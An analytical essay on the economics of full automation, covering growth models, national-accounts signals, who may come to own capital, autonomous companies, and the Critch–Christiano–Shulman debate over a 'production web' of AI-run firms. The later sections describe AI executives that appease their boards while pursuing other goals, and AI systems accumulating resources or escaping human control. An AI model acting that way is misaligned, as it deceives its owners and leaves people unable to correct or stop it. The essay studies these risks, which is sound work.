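In 1960, the economist Michio Morishima added people who spend to von Neumann's growth model. As HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains, growth then equals the rate of profit multiplied by the savings rate, the share of profit that owners reinvest. In the steel and robot loop, 40 units of input yield 100 units of output, so profit is 60, or 150% of the input. If people take 20% of output, they take a third of the profit, and reinvesting the rest produces growth of 100%, which is the doubling in the table. If they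 take 60% of output, they take all the profit and growth stops.

The same loop, with the same steel mills, can provide for people or not, depending on who has a claim on the output. Alexander's two companies would both accept money, so anyone with enough of it could buy steel for a house. But no one earns wages in the loop, so people would need another source of money. A tax of one third on profit, shared out equally, would give them their 20% in every period. Owning a third of the shares would also give them 20% at first, but their portion would soon fall below that if they spent their dividends while the other owners reinvested. People could also charge for ore if they owned the mines.

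No real loop could keep up von Neumann's rate of growth for long, because he assumed that land, labour and other natural factors would never run short. Automation also needs money to grow. Some of that money now comes from workers' savings, so automation that cut wages quickly could reduce its own funding. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings out of the income from machines and AI are enough to pay for further automation.

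Their model implies that automation can come to be funded entirely by owners' savings even as it makes the economy poorer, because it moves income to people who save more. In an invented example, total income is 100. Workers receive 50 and save 10% of it, while the owners of machines and AI receive 50 and save 40%. The next round of automation costs 24, so the owners' savings of 20 won't cover it without some of the workers' 5. If that round is wasteful, total income might fall to 98, with 28 going to workers and 70 to owners. The owners then save 28, which is enough to pay for a further round costing 26 without any help from workers.

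Breakaway removes a constraint on automation, but it doesn't determine who gets to consume what is produced. The owners in this example could be pension funds that belong to everybody, a few thousand families, or AI systems with their own assets.

### Korinek's economy of machines

Korinek put a version of the loop on a finite planet. His model, which treats humans and machines alike as entities that supply work and absorb resources, gives both of them something they need and cannot make more of, such as land or energy. In the simplest version in Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, output is

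Y = Tᵃ(AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵃ

T is the fixed supply of land, Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are their productivity, and a is land's share of income. Each human and each machine needs a certain amount of output to keep going. Their numbers rise when they get more than that and fall when they get less.

Suppose that a is one half, each person or machine needs one unit of output, and a machine does four times as much work as a person. Suppose also that the land can support 1 million people without machines. If people own the land, they are better off with about 670,000 machines, because each of those adds at least as much output as it uses. The land then supports 1.33 million people. But if machines own the land, it supports 4 million machines and no people, because a person would add only an eighth of the output they need to live.

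The technology is the same in both cases. Even in the case that is better for people, wages pay for only a quarter of what they consume, and rent from land pays for the rest. Korinek noted that we can describe this case as one where humans own the machines or one where the machines are free but own nothing.

A machine-only economy therefore needs machines that produce enough to cover their own upkeep and control the land and energy they use, but it needs no other customers. Korinek called it a fallacy that demand for goods requires humans, because machines that buy electricity and spare parts also provide demand. In a talk later that year, Korinek listed ways machines might gain control of resources. They could start with some, accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people, or take them by cunning or force.

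If machines keep getting more productive, the model has a bleak long run. The value of human work and the number of humans both fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

- Humans keep all the rents, so that machines never get more than their upkeep.
- Machines have no use for any of the scarce resources that go into what humans consume.
- Human work remains essential to making something that machines cannot do without.

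The middle condition looks the hardest to meet, because data centres and households already use the same electricity. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, compared humans losing their usefulness to farm horses, which worked alongside people for centuries until tractors made them useless.

The model has an obvious weakness as a forecast because it assumes that the population keeps adjusting until everyone lives at subsistence. People in rich countries have long had smaller families as they grew richer. But the model works as a demonstration that a market economy can function without people. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes Korinek's description of it as an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines".

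### Reading the US accounts

Korinek also looked for early signs of such an economy in the US national accounts. Korinek estimated that in the second quarter of 2018, humans absorbed 68% of GDP through consumption and machines absorbed 18% through investment. Another 17% was government spending, which humans and machines shared. (The total exceeds 100% because the United States imported more than it exported.) Korinek thought the 18% figure greatly understated the machines' share, because firms record most of what they spend on running and improving software as ordinary business costs.

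The 18% is too high in another respect. The US accounts count new houses as investment, even though people live in them. The split also records where goods go first, but what matters is where they end up. It would count a hospital scanner as absorbed by machines, even though patients benefit from it.

Headline growth is even less informative. In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that real GDP rose at an annual rate of 1.5% in the second quarter of 2026, while "real final sales to private domestic purchasers" rose by 4.2%. Analysts often use the second measure to judge underlying demand, but it adds consumer spending to private fixed investment, so it doesn't distinguish a boom in groceries from a boom in server farms.

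Growth could also continue while people lost their place in the economy. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an economy that seems to thrive by the usual measures while almost all its activity goes into computing infrastructure and calculations that have nothing to do with human goals. People in it might live no worse than today. We would have to look at how output and income are divided to detect such a change.

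**Consumption.** Korinek puts consumption at 68% of output in 2018, close to the 70% reported by Kulveit and colleagues, who describe the share as fairly stable. A fall to 60% might be a false alarm. In the steel and robot loop, people who take 20% of the output soon become far richer than people who take 60%. A country that spends ten years building power stations might also consume a smaller share and become richer, though the effect would be milder. The share would also fall if the government began to provide medical care that households used to buy.

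It would be a bad sign if consumption's share of GDP kept falling for decades while consumption per person, after inflation, failed to rise. The adjustment for inflation matters because spending that grew by 5% a year in dollars would have bought slightly less in the second quarter of 2026, when BEA estimated that consumer prices were rising at an annual rate of 5.3%, or 3.6% without food and energy. An average can also hide hardship, since lavish spending by a few owners could keep consumption at 70% of GDP while most people lost access to what they needed.

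Gross domestic income measures the same economy as GDP by adding up what everyone earns. Suppose employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of that income.

The gap between 49.6% and the labour share of about 60% that Kulveit and colleagues reported does not show that workers lost ten percentage points. The 60% comes from an international database that also counts part of what self-employed people earn as labour income. If a plumber leaves a company to work alone, their earnings therefore drop out of the 49.6%, but part of them still counts towards the 60%.

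The employee pay share also depends on which total we divide by. Gross income includes the money that firms set aside to replace worn-out equipment, which nobody can spend as income. In Korinek's figures for 2018, this was 16% of the total. If it were still 16%, employee pay equal to 49.6% of gross income would be 59% of what remained (49.6/84). Computers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, so a country that buys more of them has more to set aside. If the allowance rose from 16% to 18%, the pay share of gross income would fall from 49.6% to 48.4%, even though workers and owners still split the remainder as before.

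A fall in the pay share would be a more serious sign if it lasted for years on every definition, including those that count the self-employed and leave out worn-out equipment. It would matter most if households weren't replacing the lost pay with dividends, pensions or public payments. If everyone lived comfortably on dividends, the pay share would be very low, but that alone would be no reason to worry.

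Rising wages would be weak evidence that production still serves what people value. Edhan and Hellman show that near full automation, total labour income can shrink because jobs disappear, while average income in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises. In a later talk, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek expected automation to be good for wages up to some threshold and then to make them collapse. If that is right, people who watch wages might get little warning.

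**Investment in computing** is the figure most likely to be misread, because server farms look like the machines' own consumption. Korinek treated technology companies as early examples of artificial agents, and Darden School of Business cites the $20 billion they spent on server farms in 2018, about 0.1% of US GDP, as an example of the resources such agents absorb. But many of those servers stored family photographs and delivered films, so their final users were households. A surge in such spending is a false alarm if people, or firms that sell to people, are paying for what the computers do.

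We can trace what a data centre's work is used for by starting with its list of customers. If $6 billion of its $10 billion annual revenue comes from hospitals, shops and individual subscribers, we can trace most of its work to a human use. If the other $4 billion comes from companies training new AI models, we have to ask who will pay for those models. They may be like the tractors in the invented economy, which led to more food, or like the machines that steel and machine makers bought for themselves. If computing companies' sales to one another grew as a share of their total sales over many years, with no matching rise in sales to anyone else, that would be a sign of a loop.

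The national accounts would not directly show whether production ends in something a person wants. They have no separate entry for an owner that wants hardware for its own sake. If an AI system with its own assets bought a billion dollars' worth of chips and never used them to produce anything for sale, a statistician would probably record the purchase as a company's investment. The resulting increases in electricity and memory chip prices might reach people's bills before any table recorded the purchase as something other than production.

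## Working out who will hold the capital

People own nearly all of today's capital, directly or through companies, pension funds and governments. If they remain the "stockholders of last resort" that Alexander expected in *Ascended Economy?*, they will also own whatever that capital grows into, because profits will pass up the chain of companies until they reach a person.

### Why people might keep everything

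Profits can still reach people when companies own each other. Suppose two automated companies each own 90% of the other, and people own the remaining 10% of each. If one company pays out $100, people get $10 and the other company gets $90. The other company then pays $9 to people and $81 back to the first, and so on. The payments to people eventually add up to the whole $100.

If the companies tried to cut people out by buying the last 10% of each other, shareholders who understood the arrangement would ask for the full value of both companies, because their small stakes carry a claim to everything the companies earn. To pay that price, the companies would have to hand over all their assets. A fair sale is therefore unlikely to produce an ownerless company with money of its own. For such a company to have wealth, somebody has to give it away, lose it, or pay it to a machine as wages.

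Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubted that wages would make AI systems rich. If AI does all the work and nobody pays it, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Davidson also saw no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning property. A person who tells an AI to make as much money as possible, and never checks on it, can compete just as hard as an AI that keeps the money. Even if AIs did earn wages, people could quickly make more chips and run more copies, which would drive an AI's pay down towards the cost of the computing it runs on and leave it nothing to save.

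A commenter objected that the same argument would rule out lasting profits for companies, since competition also pushes their revenue down towards their expenses. Yet some companies earn more than they spend, reinvest the difference and gain a lasting advantage. Even if AI systems earned $10 trillion a year and spent 98% of it on computing, they could still save $200 billion. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close, and thought governments could easily tax AI income at more than 50%.

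Another commenter pointed out that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, however good their advisers were. But the same rules would presumably keep out most AI systems too, so they help explain how a few people could get much richer than everyone else more than how machines could get richer than people. The commenter's stronger point seems to be that living off capital leaves people more exposed. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve.

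### What software can own

Courts treat companies, but not AI systems, as persons that can own property. Software can, however, run a company.

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, described a company that carries on without owners. Someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), a common type of US business whose owners are legally called members. They sign an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a certain program decides, and then they withdraw. The company now has no members, but it can still hold money and sign contracts.

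Critics doubted that the statutes allow this. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) argued that they do, and in a post for Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) argued that it hardly matters whether the number of members is actually zero. An LLC could have thousands of members who may act only unanimously, so in practice they couldn't act at all. Because courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the place where it was formed, one permissive state would be enough. A paper summarized on Oxford Law Blogs (2016) suggested that German, Swiss and UK company law could also accommodate an autonomous system.

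LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, was more alarmed. Algorithms can lawfully have sole control of most types of company in most countries, and governments, particularly in the United States, cannot find out who controls the companies they register. If one government tried to regulate algorithm-controlled companies, they could move to another that competes for their registration. LoPucki expected them to do best at first in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies.

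Software may not need legal title if it can hold money in practice. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing app that takes payment in bitcoin and offers a cut to anybody who supplies the processing power to run it. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to close the business.

Foundations offer a more respectable route because they have no shareholders. Alexander's automated charity for mathematics could be one. US law requires foundations to spend at least 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel (2025) note in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on inequality under full automation, that this requirement would matter little if returns were much higher than they are now. A foundation that spends 5% of its assets each year stays about the same size if it earns 5%, but grows by more than 23% a year if it earns 30%.

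Some US states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee as having done so, although The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed Tennessee's bill as pending in June. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. It isn't clear that such a ban would affect a company without members, since the company is the legal person and the software only makes its decisions. A bill in the Ohio Legislature would go further and bar AI systems from serving as officers or directors.

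Legal scholars disagree about what the rules should be. Arbel (2026) proposes an "A-corp", which AIs would run and humans would own. It would hold the computing power and other resources that the AIs need, so AIs could use capital without having the final claim to it. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, oppose personhood for AI and recommend that natural persons stay in control. Whatever the rules, it may be hard to keep track of what software holds. In a paper whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, Claudio Zucca points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can spread one business across a great many of them.

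A non-human owner is therefore legally conceivable now, at least in the United States. But each of these routes starts with a person giving up a claim, so the sums will probably be small at first.

### How quickly ownership could leak away

Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that people would probably lose most of their share of the world's capital even if they started with all of it and the transition was peaceful. Millidge compares them to the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class of landowners held most of the capital in nearly every society and controlled its politics. Factories, railways and canals needed huge investments, which should have favoured people who already had money. Yet within one or two centuries the aristocracy was of only minor importance.

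Part of Millidge's explanation is that the best returns came from new kinds of capital. Someone who owned a share of every established business would still have missed much of the growth, because new firms often expanded using their own profits and needed little outside money. Even today, nobody can buy a fund that holds a stake in every start-up.

Owners also can't charge each user what the capital is worth to that user. Suppose a landowner lets fields to farmers for £10 an acre, and a manufacturer could pay £500 an acre and still make money. The landowner doesn't know this, and the neighbours are also offering land at £10, so the manufacturer keeps almost all the difference. An AI agent that rented computers at the market price and used them better than their owner expected could build up savings in the same way, if the law let it keep the money.

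The comparison is weaker than it looks. Many heirs of the old nobility are still rich, and the kings and nobles who lost everything often lost it to revolution or land reform. More importantly, the manufacturers were working for themselves. If most of them had wanted only to enrich the aristocracy, the aristocracy would have done very well out of the Industrial Revolution. People might benefit in the same way if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted. Millidge accepted that businesses have little direct reason to build AI agents with independent long-term goals, and expected such agents to come from mistakes, hostile people, or a gradual extension of autonomy.

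Millidge also argued that leaking just 1% of value to newcomers in each round of growth would shrink people's share geometrically. It makes a great difference what the 1% is a percentage of. Suppose everyone's capital earns the same return g per round, nothing leaks back, and newcomers keep 1% of people's gains. People's wealth then grows by 0.99g while total wealth grows by g, so after n rounds their share is

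((1 + 0.99g) / (1 + g))ⁿ

If newcomers instead take 1% of all the wealth people hold each round, people's share after n rounds is 0.99ⁿ, whatever the growth rate. The first arrangement is like a fund manager who charges 1% of profits, and the second is like one who charges 1% of assets.

| What leaks each round | Growth per round | Rounds until people's share halves | People's share once the economy is 1,000 times larger |
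|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of gains | 10% | about 760 | 94% |
| 1% of gains | 100% | about 140 | 95% |
| 50% of gains | 10% | 15 | 3% |
| 50% of gains | 100% | between 2 and 3 | 6% |
| 1% of wealth | 10% | 69 | 48% |
| 1% of wealth | 100% | 69 | 90% |

A leak of 1% of gains would hardly matter, because at 10% growth it would halve people's share only after the economy had grown more than 10³¹-fold, which no planet could support. But Millidge thought existing owners probably capture less than half of new value in practice. If half of all gains leaked at 10% growth, then by the time the economy was 1,000 times larger, people would own 3% of it and be about 34 times richer. Millidge expected a similar outcome, in which people live much better but their relative power collapses.

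All these figures assume that nothing flows back. Non-human owners might pay taxes that governments spend on people, or lose money to people in bad deals. Suppose people lose a fraction a of their wealth each round and non-human owners lose a fraction b of theirs to people. If people's share is s, their share in the next round is (1 − a)s + b(1 − s), which stops changing when

s = b / (a + b)

If people regularly lose 1% of their capital to non-human owners and get back 3% of what those owners hold, people's share of all capital settles at 75%. If they get back only 0.1%, it settles at 9%. A regular flow in both directions keeps their share above zero even when returns differ. With 1% flowing each way, people would end up with half of all capital if returns were equal, and about 17% if they earned 5% while non-human owners earned 10%. Their share would keep falling towards zero only if capital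 flowed solely from people to non-human owners, or if the flow back to people also dwindled.

### Why the most patient owner ends up with nearly everything

People could lose their share without any leak, just by spending more. Suppose they consume 1% of their wealth at the start of each year and reinvest the rest. If a pure accumulator reinvests everything and earns the same return, the ratio of people's wealth to the accumulator's falls by 1% a year, whatever that return is.

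If people start with 99% of all capital, the accumulator catches up after about 460 years. After another 460 years, people have 1%. If they consume 4% of their wealth each year, the accumulator catches up in about 110 years. None of this makes people poor. With a return of 5%, people who consume 1% of their wealth each year spend about a fifth of their income, and their wealth doubles every 18 years.

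The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, and separately Alvaro Sandroni, worked out when markets select owners in this way. Their results build on the kind of planner that Negishi used. Suppose owner i values utility next year at a fraction βᵢ of utility today, so that a more patient owner has a higher β. The planner gives owner i's utility in year t a weight of αᵢβᵢᵗ. If utility is the logarithm of consumption, then any two owners consume in the ratio

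cᵢ / cⱼ = (αᵢ / αⱼ) × (βᵢ / βⱼ)ᵗ

The αs reflect what the owners had at the start and never change, while the other term shrinks every year for the less patient owner. Impatient owners gradually spend down their wealth and lose influence as buyers. If two owners start level with βs of 0.96 and 0.99, the less patient one consumes less than 5% as much as the other after a century.

Among equally patient owners, wealth moves towards those who predict best, because an owner who misjudges the odds will keep making bets that look good but turn out badly on average. The results assume that owners can trade claims on every future outcome and that courts enforce those claims. They also concern shares of total consumption, so an owner whose share shrinks doesn't necessarily consume less if the economy keeps growing.

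### What it costs to preserve human values

People don't have to consume a fixed percentage of their wealth as they get richer. Suppose they start with 99% of all capital, consume 1% of their wealth in the first year, and consume the same amount every year after that. At a 5% return, about a fifth of their initial wealth would pay for this forever. The rest could compound as fast as the accumulator's wealth, so people's share would never fall below about 98.7%.

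Carl Shulman applied this reasoning to an extreme case on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), in which two civilizations set out to colonize the universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Locusts gain little by spending nothing on happiness, because the Eudaimonians can also expand at nearly full speed and start making happy lives only once there is nothing left to reach.

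Until then, their values are just extra instructions in their probes' memory. Shulman guessed that carrying them might slow a probe by a trillionth. Over 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind the Locusts, which is much less than the difference chance would make. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light years out of reach, so the race ends while the gap is still negligible. The penalty would eventually be decisive only if the race never ended.

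The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it takes a lot of foresight and self-control to compete as hard as everyone else and then stop. Shulman replied that it should be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used Shulman's argument against Andrew Critch, who had described a future in which automated companies trade with one another and gradually stop serving people. Christiano agreed that competition would make companies produce and save a lot. But he argued that a company working for its shareholders can do that too, and that its saving doesn't determine what anyone eventually does with the proceeds. He thought the more likely dangers were a race into space with insecure property rights, or war between blocs that save at different rates.

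Critch accepted that supporting humans would take very few resources in the long run, but thought that ignoring human values could be a real advantage early on. Boards that stop to consult their automated chief executives would fall behind boards that don't. All the boards might prefer to slow down but still fail to agree to do it.

Suppose companies that consult people grow by 50% a year and those that don't grow by 60%. If the two groups start with equal wealth, the first has 34% of the total after ten years and 22% after twenty. This loss is very different from Shulman's trillionth because it occurs while people are still deciding what they want and checking whether they are getting it. In the case of a probe with fixed instructions, both are already done.

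Shulman's argument therefore establishes that storing values takes few resources, but not that consulting people does. How much this matters depends on how long the race lasts. If consulting people stopped being a handicap after ten years, they would keep the 34%, which is still a great deal despite the large loss. People also need food and housing during the race, so they can't delay consumption as easily as a probe can, although the cost of those needs should become a tiny part of a fast-growing economy unless land and energy become scarce.

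### How a few people could end up with most of it

The arithmetic of saving has so far been applied to a single owner, but it also works between people. Trammell and Patel apply it to the thesis of Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated more machines, there weren't enough workers to use them, so returns fell and wages rose. Once robots can do all the work, this correction stops, because new machines no longer need workers.

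Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and poorer people's wealth is largely in their homes, which aren't used to make robots or software. If nearly all income came from capital, they expect the Gini coefficient for income might reach about 0.95, even if everybody then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

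Ownership of capital would probably become more concentrated, because people differ in how much they save and what returns they earn. The share of US corporate capital in private firms has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors are mostly shut out of these firms. Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up, which is to import equipment and make better use of cheap labour. Natural resources wouldn't make up for that loss soon, since they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

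Who ends up with the capital also depends on how owners handle risk. The Kelly rule gives the stake that maximizes the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. If an investor can repeat forever a bet with a 60% chance of doubling the stake and a 40% chance of losing it, the rule is to stake 20% of their wealth each time, which typically makes it grow by 2% a round. Staking 5% typically makes it grow by 0.9%. Staking 50% produces the highest average wealth of the three, because of a few enormous winners, but an investor who does so typically loses 3.3% a round. Trammell and Patel conclude that if owners save at the same rate and have the same opportunities, those who invest roughly as the rule prescribes will almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

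The economist Brian Albrecht questioned whether labour's share of income will fall to zero in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026). For that to happen, either workers must be worthless at every task, or capital must grow faster than labour forever. Capital can keep growing that fast only if its returns always exceed what savers demand plus what they lose as machines wear out. Rapid progress makes this harder because machines become obsolete sooner. If investors want 5% a year, a $100,000 robot that lasts ten years has to earn about $15,000 in its first year. If a better model will make it worthless after two years, it has to earn about $55,000 in that first year.

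Albrecht thinks capital's share of income could rise to 60% or 70% and stop there. This is a good objection to the claim that workers will end up with nothing, but a weaker objection to the claim about inequality. If owners of capital received 70% of income and ownership remained as concentrated as it is now, income would still be far more unequal than today.

Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, considered the milder case in which everyone has equally good AI advisers and earns the same return, so that shares of wealth stay fixed instead of diverging. He gave several reasons why this might not last. Voters who tolerate rich entrepreneurs might tax rich people who are immortal and unemployed. Large families would divide their fortunes, so that with four children in each generation, a grandchild would inherit a sixteenth. But some rich people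 would have few children, and their fortunes would stay whole. Alexander also argued that timing could create as much inequality as class. If returns were 1,000-fold in the first year, someone who invested half of a $50,000 basic income would have $25 million, while a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing.

It is also unclear how much this inequality would matter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, would happily live in a world where he was a thousand times richer and other people owned galaxies, if its politics were stable. Patel finds such inequality hard to justify in itself. Mowshowitz grants that great wealth tends to turn into political power, which could undermine that stability. In that world, people without capital would depend on redistribution or charity to survive, though a very small tax could support them.

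Mowshowitz's main complaint is that Trammell and Patel assume people will remain the owners. If AI systems may own capital, he argues, the best returns should go to the systems whose job is to seek them, and those systems would end up with everything. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson found it odd that the essay has such capable AI remain under human control and subject to the property law of 2025. These objections don't change the arithmetic, but they limit its use to working out which owners gain on others while the law protects them all equally.

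Mowshowitz also found it funny that Trammell and Patel expect charitable trusts to hold a growing share of capital but don't consider AIs as owners. A trust and an AI owner may be hard to tell apart. Trammell and Patel expect rich families to rely increasingly on trusts that stop heirs from spending their inheritance quickly, because a family that squandered its fortune in an automated economy could almost never earn it back. The strictest trusts would grow fastest. If an AI managed a trust and reinvested everything, and no living heir could withdraw money or direct it, the trust would be a non-human owner, even if it carried the family's name.

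## Checking whether owners direct the firms they own

People could own every share in every company and still get little from them if whoever or whatever runs the companies uses the money for something else.

### Owning a company without running it

In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed that shareholders had lost control of many large American companies. Ownership had spread so widely that often nobody held enough shares to direct the managers. Economists call this the separation of ownership and control. By their count, managers controlled 44% of the 200 largest companies outside finance, and those companies held 58% of the group's wealth.

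If the managers of a company worth $1 billion waste $10 million on a grand headquarters, an investor with $10,000 of shares loses $100. Investigating the waste and persuading thousands of strangers to vote against it would cost the investor far more than $100, so the investor does nothing, and the other shareholders do nothing for the same reason.

Yet shareholders as a group did well over the following century. Courts punish managers who steal. A company that wants to raise money has to treat investors decently. When a company is run badly enough, its share price falls, and an outsider can buy a majority of the shares and replace the managers. These restraints could weaken in an automated economy. A company that pays for all its growth out of its own profits doesn't need investors' goodwill, and a buyer can replace the managers only if somebody else knows how to run the business.

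### When a higher share price leaves shareholders worse off

Owners can also lose when managers do as they are told. The economist Milton Friedman argued that companies should just make money, since shareholders who care about good causes can donate their dividends. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales replied in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017) that this works only if shareholders can repair a harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. In their example, a shareholder who worries about mass shootings would rather a shop stopped selling high-capacity gun magazines than receive a dividend to spend on gun control.

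The same problem arises even when shareholders care only about their own interests. Suppose a chemical company is worth $100 million, but would be worth $110 million if it dumped its waste in a river instead of treating it. Its shareholders are diversified, so they own small stakes in many companies, including fisheries and hotels downstream. Some of them also live there. The dumping would raise the value of their shares in the chemical company by $10 million but cost them $15 million in other ways, leaving them $5 million worse off overall.

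An investor who owns 1% of the shares and bears 1% of the damage gains $100,000 from the dumping but loses $150,000, and so would vote against it. A founder who owns 30% of the shares and bears 2% of the damage gains $3 million and loses $300,000. The other shareholders can outvote the founder if each share carries one vote, but they may not be able to if the founder's shares carry extra votes, as founders' shares do at many technology companies.

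Hart and Zingales also explained how a harm can go ahead when most shareholders oppose it. Suppose a buyer who owns nothing downstream offers $104 million for the chemical company, with a lower price for anyone who sells late. No small shareholder can block the takeover or protect the river by refusing to sell, so each takes the money, even though together they gain $4 million and lose $15 million.

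Their remedy was to let shareholders vote on such policies directly. That would protect shareholders but nobody else. If the dumping cost shareholders only $5 million and cost townspeople without shares $100 million, the shareholders would still gain by approving it.

An AI chief executive instructed to maximize the share price would dump the waste, and it would be following its instructions. So even if the owners' instructions determine what a firm does, we also need to know whether those instructions match what the owners want.

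### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post from 2021, Andrew Critch described how people might lose control of firms that they still owned. The "production web" in the story is a group of automated companies that supply each other. It develops roughly like this:

1. Software companies sell "management assistants" that study a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work.
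2. Firms that let the software decide can negotiate faster and handle more deals. The rest fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes reaches the chief executive.
3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities start trading with each other. Together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, they can eventually operate without supplies from anyone else.
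4. One firm develops a version of the software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these firms. The workers get generous retirement packages.
5. Banks are too slow for the firms, which switch to digital currencies. Regulators lose the paper trail.
6. People can buy plenty of cheap goods, so it is hard to convince a court that the firms harm consumers. Board members can't tell whether the firms are "serving or merely appeasing humanity".
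7. By the time people are sure that the firms are pursuing something else, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms no longer have any reason to keep people happy. Farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen run short, because machines can do without them.

Each firm in the story pursues whatever its software learned from training on business practices that worked in the early years, even though it seems to be maximizing production in its industry.

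Critch told the story several times, changing the order of the steps or who took them. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports on how the firms' spending will benefit society. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and their economies boom, so the stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Critch compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. The group gets there even if the leader changes or someone wanders off and has to catch up. Competition could likewise push firms to the same end whoever took each step, so correcting or shutting down one company might not be enough.

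The scenario in which steel and robot companies supply only each other depends on an owner who wants growth for its own sake. In this scenario, people own the firms from the beginning and nobody wants the result, so it is less obvious why the firms would stop serving their owners.

### Whether loyal firms would stop paying their shareholders

Paul Christiano raised this objection in the discussion that followed the post. He argued that a firm loyal to its shareholders can compete and save as hard as any other, so it should eventually give them the proceeds. He asked when the aim of benefiting shareholders would disappear if every machine in the firm shared it. A loyal AI chief executive would warn the board that the firms were heading for a disaster. If loyal machines could keep factories supplied with electricity, they should put at least as much effort into keeping people supplied with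 air.

Critch answered that loyalty is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive meets often with the board, whose corrections keep its decisions close to what the members want. But these meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to consult them less. The AI may warn the members that they will like its decisions less, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. The boards would all rather slow down together, but Critch noted that antitrust law makes such agreements between competitors harder. He expected firms to succeed in bargaining over simple goals, such as producing more, and to fail over complicated ones, such as protecting what humans value.

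He also warned against treating almost perfect loyalty as perfect. If 1 stands for perfect loyalty, multiplying it by itself a million times still gives 1, but doing the same with 0.9999 gives practically zero. This assumes nobody corrects errors along the way. If a board could fully correct its AI after every thousand decisions, the figure would never fall below about 0.90. Whether the danger is serious depends partly on how well occasional check-ins work.

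Christiano denied that an AI like this was nearly loyal. If it keeps its owners happy with each decision while drifting further from what they really want, it is plainly misaligned, meaning it doesn't do what its owners intend. The same is true if it takes their property and returns it only when they watch it every day. The AI systems in the story know they could do much better for their shareholders and don't care. To Christiano, the obvious remedy was to build AI that does what its owners want.

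Critch thought that companies already had good reasons to work on that, and that an extra researcher would do more good by studying how companies and countries could reach agreements. Another participant replied that people with loyal AI could have it design those agreements.

Carl Shulman argued that governments could stop the process even if boards couldn't. By his figures at the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, of a world total of over $130 trillion. AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with each other. If their AI advisers were loyal, their leaders would learn that the process would kill them too. There are few enough of them to make a deal,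 and they could accept a large slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else.

Shulman allowed for one exception, in which small firms or countries caught up with the great powers in AI or weapons before the great powers could prevent it. Critch was less confident in governments. He saw a 10% or greater chance that two or more cultures would race this century to give up control of their technology until humanity died out. Shulman replied that the United States and China might well wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, but that they probably wouldn't.

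Christiano seems right that "loyal" is the wrong word, since hardly anyone would use it for a manager who let the shareholders suffocate. But that doesn't refute Critch's account of how boards might come to rely on such a manager, and Shulman accepted part of that account when he said that competition is the main reason anyone would give an inadequately aligned AI so much freedom. They agree that unreliable AI and pressure to use it would be dangerous together, and disagree mostly about which of the two is easier to fix.

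### What evidence would settle the dispute

One reader of the exchange thought the answer depended on how much work check-ins take. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, an AI that needs them is only slightly misaligned, and Critch's description fits. If a check-in requires a large fraction of the work it took to train the system, the AI was badly misaligned to begin with.

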